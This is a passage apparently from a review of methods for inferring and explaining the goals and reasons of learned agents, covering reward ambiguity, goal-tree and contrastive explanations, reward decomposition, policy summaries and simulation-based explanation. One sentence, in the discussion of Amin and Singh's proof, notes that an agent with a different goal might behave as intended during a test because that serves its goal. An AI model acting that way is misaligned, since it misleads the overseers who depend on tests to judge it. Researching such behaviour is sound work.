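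The permanent part, called representational, is mostly harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes which policy is best. A robot's best policy is the same whether it values a lit porch at 10 points or 20, as long as all its other rewards scale in proportion. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good, but an agent with that reward function would favour lit porches only by coincidence.

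The kind of ambiguity that can mislead people, which Amin and Singh call experimental, arises when two different reward functions both make the observed behaviour optimal. They recommend watching the agent in other environments to rule out more of the possible reward functions. Suppose the delivery robot values a lit porch at $L$ and the right address at $A$, both positive, and discounts the future by 0.9 per step. In the simulator, the house at the right address was also the one with the lit porch, so any values of $L$ and $A$ fit. The engineers now turn off the customer's light and turn on the light of another house at the same distance. If the robot goes to the lit house, $L$ must be at least as large as $A$. They then make the lit house four steps farther away than the customer's. If the robot still goes to the lit house, then $0.9^4 L \geq A$, so $L$ is at least 1.5 times $A$.

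Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of environments to remove the experimental ambiguity. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and keeps the same reward function throughout. Arghal and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold for language-model agents, and their own agent made many non-optimal moves. They add that a system with a different goal might behave as intended during a test because doing so serves that goal. For these agents, further tests can narrow down the possible goals but do not guarantee a unique answer.

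### Habit or goal?

Dazeley and colleagues doubt that some agents have learned a goal. In their view, a model-free agent, which learns a policy without a model of its surroundings, learns "a habit, rather than a goal", because it does not work out the effects of its actions and connect them with a goal. They consider the distinction trivial for most applications, because an agent with only one goal has learned a habit that achieves it.

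The objection is weak on Dennett's account, because a habit of going to lit porches can make the robot as predictable as a desire to reach them would. It matters more for explaining what caused the behaviour, or for predicting what the robot will do when its usual route no longer works.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan rather than only act from habit. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. They counted the agent as planning if it formed sequences of possible actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose what to do partly on that basis.

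The researchers trained simple probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board, so they were not just solving the puzzle themselves. Together, their predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The agent sometimes seemed to begin with an obvious route that would not work and then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it more time to compute, its plans became more accurate.

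They then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations so that the network represented the long route as its plan. With edits to a single layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded 4% to 34% of the time. The grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B did not obtain this kind of causal evidence.

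The Sokoban result shows that model-free agents can learn more than habits. But Bush and colleagues changed only the agent's route, and the agent still had the goal of putting every box on a target. Their network's internal layout also matches the game board, which makes plans easier to find than in most networks. They report similar evidence from a second type of network and a second game, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Developers therefore need to check whether a particular agent plans.

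### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might also want the cheese only if it can eat it today. Each description of its goal leads to a different measurement.

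Other agents make the problem harder. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods that account for this reasoning become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows, and the simpler models that make measurement feasible leave it out.

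Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside networks, because different systems, or different parts of one system, could pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent, as when a mouse learns to find cheese by searching for something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

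The experiment is weak evidence against probing agents. The networks were classifiers that sorted points into groups, so they were not trained to bring about later outcomes. The test also used raw weights, whereas Bush and colleagues read an agent's activations while it was playing and then changed its behaviour by editing those activations.

The argument about detail is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues accept much of it when they say that their score depends on the choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of that system. But once an investigator has chosen the candidate goals and the situations, which goal best predicts the agent's behaviour is a factual question. If two goals differ in a detail that matters, a test can often show which one predicts better. The company may not care whether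 its robot is drawn to porch lights or to bright lights in general until a car parks with its headlights on. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### What a goal explanation may claim

Suppose the delivery company wants to tell customers that its robot is trying to reach a lit porch. On Dennett's account, the company can claim that thinking of the robot this way is a good guide to what it will do, at least on streets like those where people have watched it, but not that anything in the robot's network represents a porch.

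With a behavioural measure, the company can report that lit porches predict the robot's turns better than addresses do, by how much and on which streets. The explanation should also list the goals the engineers considered, because one they never thought of might predict the turns better still.

Mechanistic evidence could support the stronger claim that an internal representation of a lit porch makes the robot turn. To justify that claim, the engineers would have to change the representation and see the robot go somewhere else. A probe that reads the position of the lit porch would show only that the network contains this information, not that the information explains the turn.

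On all three accounts, the explanation has to be about the learned goal. If a developer wrote the preset goal into the explanation instead, the robot would report that it was delivering the parcel to the customer, even on an evening when it was carrying the parcel next door.

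## Explaining behaviour by reasons

A person who knows an agent's goal may still not understand its behaviour. A commander may know that a robot set out to inspect three bridges, but not why it came back after two. To explain this, the robot has to give its reasons: what it was trying to do at that point, what it believed, and why it preferred one option to another.

### What an agent should be able to explain

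One debriefing can illustrate all four abilities that Langley and colleagues require. Suppose the bridge robot is reporting to its commander after six hours out of contact.

An autonomous agent should be able to explain its planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose as it did. For example, a robot might report that the river road was 40 minutes shorter, but that it took the ridge because it expected the river road to be muddy.

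The agent should also be able to report its actions at different levels of detail. It might start with "I inspected two of the three bridges." The commander can then ask about the second bridge, and then about a single photograph.

When events depart from the plan, the agent should explain what changed and how it responded. The robot found the road to the third bridge under water. A detour would have taken two hours, but the robot had only 90 minutes of battery left, so it turned back. Langley and colleagues also want the agent to suggest what would have been better in hindsight, such as visiting the third bridge first, and to discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.

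These explanations have to use terms that people find familiar. The robot may store the flood as a block of map cells marked as hard to cross, but it should tell the commander that the road was flooded.

Langley and colleagues think such an agent needs three elements. The first is internal representations suited to explanation, with terms for places, activities, the choices it faced and the criteria it applied. The second is an episodic memory, a record of particular events that includes the options it rejected. The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and put the answer into words. If the robot had logged only the route it drove, it could not tell the commander anything about the river road.

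An agent with all of this could still explain itself badly, so Langley and colleagues propose having people rate its answers and testing whether they can predict what the agent will do next.

### How people explain actions

The demand for familiar terms draws on research into how people explain behaviour. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues summarize the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who distinguishes three kinds of reason people give for their actions: desires, beliefs and "valuings". A valuing is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. For example, someone may walk to work on a winter morning because they want exercise, believe the paths are clear and enjoy snow.

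*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought findings like these to AI researchers. People often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they answer by selecting from an event's many causes. The bridge robot turned back because of the flood, the state of its battery and the length of the detour, among other things. If the commander asks why it didn't take the detour, she needs to hear about the battery. Miller recommends treating explanation as a conversation, in which a good answer follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, such as being relevant. The conversation doesn't have to use words, since a user could ask by clicking on an object and get a picture in reply.

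Miller also cites an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations of those agents in the same terms they use for human behaviour. This gives designers a reason to use words such as "want", but it does not establish whether a learned policy has anything the word describes.

### An experiment with self-driving cars

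In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. Each of 54 participants watched seven animations. For each one, they described what the car did, explained why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, said how the situation influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the 986 usable explanations from the last three tasks.

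Explanations of why the car acted, or of what influenced it, were rated slightly higher than explanations of what would have changed its behaviour. Asking "why" had no clear advantage over asking about influences. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the raters thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. In every task, this predicted ratings better than references to other traffic or the road layout did.

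Earlier experiments had favoured what-if explanations, but for much simpler systems. In one, a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied to learn that three drinks would have kept the person under the limit than that five had put them over it. That program is in effect a classifier, so the contrast is some evidence, though not from a controlled comparison, that people want different explanations for classifiers and agents. Gyevnar and colleagues also asked only for what-if explanations that changed the scene, such as "if there were no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". They did not ask for ones that changed the car's action, such as "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them", which do convey a purpose.

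The researchers told half of the writers that the car was self-driving and let the other half think of it as an ordinary car. This made no significant difference to how much purpose the explanations contained or how good they seemed. But the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so the result covers only how people write explanations of human and machine drivers, not how they receive them.

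The ratings measured whether an explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, but not whether it was true, so a false purpose might have scored just as well.

### Do people invent a reason when they get none?

The driving study offers some support for the claim by Anjomshoae and colleagues that people who get no explanation make one up. When participants only had to describe the car's actions, 138 of their 361 descriptions (38%) contained phrases the researchers counted as signs of purpose.

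The figure probably overstates the habit. The most common of these phrases was "wait to", and a person who writes that the car waited for pedestrians to cross may just be reporting what happened. The participants also knew the car's destination and had to answer a "why" question about the same scene. More importantly, the study does not show that the reasons they supplied were wrong. Testing that would require an agent whose actual reasons are known and differ from the obvious ones.

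### Reading reasons from a goal tree

A BDI agent's actual reasons are available. Winikoff and colleagues generate explanations from a goal tree, a diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals and finally into actions. At some points in the tree the agent must do everything listed, and at others it chooses one option. In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee and has three ways to get it.

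| Option | Possible if | Coffee | Cost | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | bad | free | get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | good | free | go to the office, get a pod, make coffee |
| Shop | Jo has money | very good | high | go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Suppose Jo cares most about quality. Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money, so he goes to the shop. Someone then asks, "Why did you pay at the shop?" The program builds its answer as follows.

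1. It looks for the action in the log. If Jo never paid, the question makes no sense and the program rejects it.
2. It collects the conditions that the action required. Jo had money.
3. It goes to each point where Jo had a choice and notes what made the chosen option possible, what ruled out other options, and which possible options he liked less. Ann was out, and Jo preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee.
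4. It checks whether the action prepared for a later one. Jo had to pay in order to get the coffee.
5. It adds the goal that the action served, which was to get coffee from the shop. It leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee, because the narrower one already implies it.
6. It adds any option that Jo tried without success. If he had gone to Ann's office first and found that she had left for a meeting, the answer would include the failed attempt.

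The answer comes from the same structure that produced the choice, which is a strong reason to consider it faithful. But it has the same limitation that van Lent and colleagues found in their training game. The tree records that Jo ranks quality above price but not why, because the programmer wrote in only the ranking.

Winikoff and colleagues then asked 109 people to rank five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The most popular explanations gave a specific preference, or a preference together with beliefs. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a similar survey about a phone assistant that buys its owner an unexpected bus ticket home. The odds that people would favour an explanation were about 11 times as high if it included a preference, 2.3 times as high if it included beliefs, and 1.7 times as high if it included the assistant's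 desire. Mentioning a preparatory step cut the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation had one, so its length may have been the problem.

The explanation that respondents in the phone survey liked best gave beliefs and preferences but did not mention a goal. This need not count against "goal-driven" explanation, because the owner could already assume that the assistant was helping her get home, but didn't know why it had picked the bus. When people already know the goal, they may learn more from hearing how the agent chose between ways of reaching it.

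### Why this rather than that?

Full explanations from a goal tree can be long. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) shortens them by answering "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is an alternative called the foil.

Suppose an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card and uses it in the kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card or used its money to buy coffee at the shop, and Ann is out. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

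If someone then asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the method finds the point in the tree where those two actions diverge. It leaves out the agent's reasons for going to the kitchen, because they would be the same in either case. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions. This step relies on Grice's maxims, because a person who asks about one action implies that the earlier ones made sense to her. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

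People often leave the foil unstated. In that case the method finds every valid foil, roughly any action that the agent could have started on instead, and combines the answers:

$$E_{X/?} = \bigcup_{f \in \mathrm{foils}(X)} E_{X/f}$$

Here $E_{X/f}$ is the set of reasons for doing $X$ instead of $f$. Winikoff tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once full explanations had more than about ten parts. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer the same kind of question for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, by combining an agent's plans with its execution trace.

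Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, with 104 participants remaining after he removed careless or inconsistent responses. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side.

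| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Which kind people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | It had reached the responder with the undelivered supplies | No clear preference |
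| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that the spatula explanation failed because it used the wrong foil. The method compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it didn't mention that the first side was ready. The charging example seems to have the same fault. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so people would wonder why it flew to the charging station instead. The method compared flying to the station with charging there, so it left out the low battery, which was the reason they needed. Letting the user name the foil would avoid both mistakes.

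The groups gave contrastive and full explanations similar scores for quality and detail. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. (The paper elsewhere swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the contrastive medians are higher either way.) In two of the six situations, contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the system had done the right thing.

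Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence. People who read no explanation may also have assumed a sensible reason of their own, but they were not asked.

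### From reactions to social norms

The coffee explanations concern one agent and its own preferences. Dazeley and colleagues describe explanations that cite a reaction or the agent's own disposition, such as its current goal, and add two levels for agents that have to deal with people. A second-order, or social, explanation cites what the agent believes about the intentions of others, and a cultural explanation cites what it thinks others expect of it.

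A delivery robot might stop at a narrow gate because it detected an object a metre ahead, which is a reaction, or because it tries to keep its parcel undamaged, which is a disposition. It might also expect an approaching cyclist to go first, or have learned that people in the town expect robots to give way. These explanations could all be true, but the last two require the robot to represent other people. If it simply brakes for any object within a metre, telling the cyclist that it stopped out of courtesy would be misleading.

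*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) treats explaining behaviour and following norms as separate abilities. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows society's norms as far as possible. Justified agency requires it to follow the norms and to explain its activities in terms of them. For example, a getaway car that reports running a red light to escape the police has explained its behaviour but not justified it. A car that obeys every traffic law but gives no reasons for its behaviour has only normative agency.

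In Langley's main example, a man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, but takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that saving a life mattered more than traffic laws. Langley hypothesises that an agent with both explainable and normative agency could justify itself in this way without any further mechanism, because it could treat norms much like its other goals. He proposes to test this by adding each ability to an agent separately and then combining them. He accepts that the hypothesis may fail, for instance if norms need richer explanations than goals do. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues are working on normative agency in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, with agents that treat norms as flexible constraints they can violate.

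### Agents without a goal tree

This approach works only because a programmer has written down the agent's reasons. A neural network trained by reward has no branch labelled "get coffee from the shop". Langley insists on genuine insight into why the agent acted, rejects plausible stories made up after the fact, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large amounts of data "will not suffice". He thinks developers should build agents that make decisions transparently. That would keep explanations true to the agent's actual reasons, but it doesn't help someone who already depends on a learned policy.

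A goal tree is also less informative than it looks. In the 2026 method, the tree need not contain scores for quality or cost. When the agent passes over an available option, the method normally records a preference for the option taken. The agent in the kitchen is said to have preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee only because it went to the kitchen when it had the money to go to the shop. This restates the choice, and it would be false if the agent had picked at random. Winikoff notes that developers can add the scores from the earlier coffee work, which would base the preference partly on something other than the choice itself.

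People can still explain a learned policy in terms of beliefs, desires and preferences, but each explanation is a hypothesis they have to test. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) builds on a method that estimates intentions from observed behaviour. The method reduces the agent's situations to a limited set of states and counts how often the agent moves from one to another. An investigator then proposes a desire, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's "intention" in a state is the probability that it will fulfil that desire, summed over every path that fulfils it. Investigators can apply this to real driving data to explain, for example, that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision.

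Each step of a path has the probability $P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$. The first factor describes the agent's choice of action and the second describes how its surroundings respond, so the measure mixes what the agent seeks with what is easy to reach. A robot on a one-way street that ends at a charger would seem intent on recharging, no matter what it was trying to do. Montese's remedy, still in development, is to compare the intention with the highest value the agent could achieve if it chose every action for that purpose. If a robot has a 0.3 chance of reaching the charger and could raise it to 0.9, it is probably after something else. If 0.3 is already the maximum, it may be trying as hard as it can, or it may have no other road to take. As with MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the investigator also has to propose the right desire.

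*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with experiments in a simulator. In its system, AXIS, a language model queries the simulator about what would have happened if a vehicle had turned, or if another vehicle had not been there. It uses the results to revise its explanation over several rounds. This resembles Johnson's reruns of his simulated pilot, except that the language model selects what to change. AXIS was tested on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Compared with baseline methods, it raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7%, and with four of the models it raised the accuracy of predictions about the vehicle's goal by 23%.

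A separate language model evaluated the explanations, so these results do not show that people would understand them better. The simulated vehicles used planning algorithms that search ahead, not the neural networks trained by reward that the objection is about. AXIS therefore shows that a system can construct reasons without reading a goal tree, but not yet that it can do so for those networks.

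## Methods for explaining a learned policy

A policy trained by reward has no goal tree, but training often produces estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Researchers can split those estimates into parts, record what went into them, or use them to find moments worth watching. They can also ignore the estimates and run the policy in a simulator to see what outcomes it produces.

Milani and colleagues divide explanations of these agents into those that explain a single action by what the agent observed, those that explain behaviour by the training process and the rewards, and those that describe the whole policy over time. No scheme has become standard. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and groups them by whether they explain an action, a sequence of steps or a policy.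 It lists 54 works that train a policy in a readable form, such as rules or a decision tree, and 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque policy. Milani and colleagues point out that a copy only approximates the original and may fail in situations that its training examples did not cover. Even exact rules can leave out the purpose of the actions, as with the delivery robot's charging threshold.

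### Reward decomposition

Suppose a hospital robot can carry medicine to a ward through either the service corridor or the main lobby. Its designers reward it for arriving quickly and penalize it for coming close to people, using energy and wearing out its wheels. Ordinary training adds these rewards and penalties into one number. If the corridor has an action value of 3.5 and the lobby 1, the robot takes the corridor, but the two values do not show which of these factors led to the choice.

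Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping the parts separate. Before training, the designer writes the reward as a sum of components $c$, each with a meaning that people can understand. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the action value splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_c R_c(s,a,s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The network has a separate output for each component. Sado and colleagues describe the training as a form of Q-learning, a standard method that improves its value estimates after every step. For each component, the update is:

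$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each step moves the estimate. Every component uses the same next action $a^*$, the one with the highest total, because the trained robot would take that action. The robot chooses by the total, so the component values are part of its decision.

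In the hospital, they might be:

| Component | Corridor | Lobby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Energy | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Delivery speed | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Wear | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1 | +2.5 |

The differences, written $\Delta_c$, already answer the question "Why the corridor rather than the lobby?". With a dozen components, though, the answer would be long. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it with a minimal sufficient explanation, an idea that, according to *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), researchers first developed for planning. The calculation has three steps:

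1. Add up the corridor's disadvantages. Here $d = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5$.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than $d$. Safety is enough by itself, because $5 > 3.5$.
3. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every advantage in that set was needed. To do this, remove the smallest advantage from the set and call what remains $v$. The disadvantages must add up to more than $v$. Safety was the only advantage, so $v = 5 - 5 = 0$, and speed is enough by itself. Wear would also be enough, but it makes sense to take the largest disadvantage first.

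The robot can therefore explain that it took the corridor because it was safer, although it was slower. Energy and wear drop out.

If the safety advantage were only 3.2, the corridor would still win, by 0.7. But safety alone would no longer outweigh the disadvantages, so the explanation would also need to include energy, bringing the total advantage to 4.2. Removing energy leaves $v = 3.2$, which is more than the 3 points lost on speed, so the explanation would also have to mention wear. Explanations tend to include more of the trade-off when the decision is closer.

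*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies the same measures to agents that adjust how a system encodes video. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* extends the method to agents that use a neural network to combine their predictions instead of adding them up.

The main weakness is that someone has to divide the reward into meaningful parts before training. This is easy for the hospital robot, but harder for a robot rewarded only after a successful delivery. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how developers can use human instructions to turn a sparse reward into more frequent rewards with a clear meaning. The agent then trains on different rewards, so the explanation applies to a different agent from the one trained on the sparse reward.

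### Summaries of a policy

The hospital's managers learn little from comparing two routes about what the robot does in a fire drill or a crowded lift. They could watch recordings of the robot, but most would show an empty corridor. A policy summary gives them a few short clips worth watching.

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir (2018), chooses clips by how much depends on the agent's next action. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

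$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the robot is alone in a corridor and its action values range from 6.8 to 7.0, the importance is 0.2. If a child runs in front of it and the action values range from −20 to 6, the importance is 26.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the importance of each state. It keeps a list of the most important states so far, each with a clip of the steps before and after it. Once the list is full, a more important state replaces the least important one. Amir and Amir used 50 simulations to produce five clips of 40 steps each, and required a gap of at least 50 steps between clips so that one incident would not fill the summary. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new state with the most similar one on the list, which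 leaves room for less important but different situations.

The formula can fail when an agent has redundant actions. In the Atari version of Ms. Pacman, "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing, so agents may rarely try one of them, and the value they assign to it can be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore used the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

A more serious problem is that the summary selects important situations using the agent's own estimates. If the hospital robot never learned that wet floors are dangerous, its action values on a wet floor would be almost equal, and the summary would leave that situation out. A summary is therefore better at showing how an agent handles dangers it has learned about than at revealing the ones it has missed.

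### Do summaries and reward bars help people?

Amir and Amir asked people to watch summaries of Pacman agents trained for different lengths of time and choose the better player. In two experiments, with 40 and 48 participants, people chose correctly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching clips from random moments, and the more varied summaries improved their choices further.

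Huber and colleagues then tested whether adding saliency maps helped. They recruited 133 people and trained three Pacman agents: one with ordinary rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants chose the better player in each pair and selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones.

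| What people watched | Better player chosen | Average score for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Better clips significantly improved the object scores with or without saliency maps, but they significantly improved the choice of player only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task. With random clips, the object score was lower with maps than without, but the test could detect only improvements, so it does not show whether this drop was more than chance.

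Reward decomposition did better in a similar pair of studies. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed some participants bar charts of an agent's component values. Participants judged which of two things the agent put first, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. After exclusions, 127 people judged cars on a simulated motorway and 159 judged Pacman agents.

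The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies, whereas HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars beat random clips only in Pacman. Across all the agents, combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS was not significantly better than showing bars for random moments. The combination seemed more useful for agents whose priorities were close together, such as a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Pacman agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.

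| What people saw | Correct about the car | Correct about the Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

These results are only suggestive, because they cover two selected agents and the margins of error for the two best car results overlap. People who saw the bars gave better answers than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips but did not feel noticeably more confident or satisfied, so asking users whether an explanation helped would have missed most of the benefit.

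Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to rank the reward components and the bars showed each component's value. They seem to have taken the cars' true priorities from the reward settings, and they determined the Pacman agents' priorities by watching several games and inspecting the agents' action values. The studies therefore show that people can read a value function from a chart, but not that they could use the chart to detect an agent whose goal differed from its reward.

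The Pacman experiment showed that the size of a reward is a poor guide to behaviour. One agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze was full of them.

### Simulating the consequences

A person who asks about the corridor may want to know what would happen on each route, and points for safety and speed do not show this. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) answer this question by simulating both courses of action.

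Their method needs the trained policy, a model of how actions change the surroundings, and a set of classifiers that translate states into concepts such as "next to a trap". Suppose someone asks the hospital robot why it didn't cross the lobby. The method turns the alternative into a policy of its own by adding a bonus $Q_I$ to the learned action values $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

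The bonus makes the robot prefer the actions the person asked about. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so after crossing the lobby the simulated robot returns to its usual behaviour. This gives a more realistic comparison than forcing it to follow the person's route to the end.

The method then runs both policies for a fixed number of steps, translates the results into concepts and removes what the two runs share. A developer marks each outcome as good or bad in advance. The robot might explain that crossing the lobby would have taken it through a crowd, while the corridor takes it past a locked door it can open.

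In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. But the researchers note that the best next move was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless to participants. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people understand or predict the agent.

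*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* objects that simulations can take a lot of computation or be impossible to run, and that explanations based on them are unsound because they are not connected to the calculation the agent used to choose. Dazeley and colleagues likewise say that some general explanation tools can predict an agent's behaviour without explaining the reasoning behind it. This is a good objection if someone wants to know what caused the choice. It matters less if they want to know what the policy tends to bring about, because a simulation with an accurate model of the environment shows this directly.

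### Recording intended outcomes

A simulation shows where a policy will lead, which can differ from the outcomes the agent based its choice on. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) try to explain an action by the future states that contributed to its value during training. They call these states the agent's intended outcome.

Yau and colleagues first prove that a trained agent's value estimates are not enough to reliably work out which outcome it was heading for when it learned them. Suppose a hospital robot stands at a junction with a nurses' station on either side. Each station has two doors, one worth 2 points and the other worth 1. The best plan is worth 2 points whether the robot turns left or right, so someone who knows only that the junction has a value of 2 cannot tell which station the robot was heading for when it learned that value. Yau and colleagues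 conclude that explanations of this kind cannot be produced after training unless the necessary information was recorded during training.

Their solution is a second table, the belief map $\mathbf{H}$. For each state and action, it stores the discounted number of times that the agent expects to reach every other state and action. Each time training updates $Q$, it updates $\mathbf{H}$ in the same way:

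$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the next action with the highest $Q$. The only difference from the usual update is that a count of visits replaces the reward. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards always gives back the action value:

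$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a')$$

Suppose the robot expects to cross a busy doorway after one step, which loses 1 point, and to hand over the medicine after two, which gains 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the map contains 0.9 discounted visits to the doorway and 0.81 to the handover. The action value is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 7.2$.

The belief map can expose mistakes that a simulation would miss. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it was too quick to stop taking cards. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21, whereas a simulation of the same hands would have shown how often it really went over. In a taxi game, maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, a practical example of the ambiguity in the proof.

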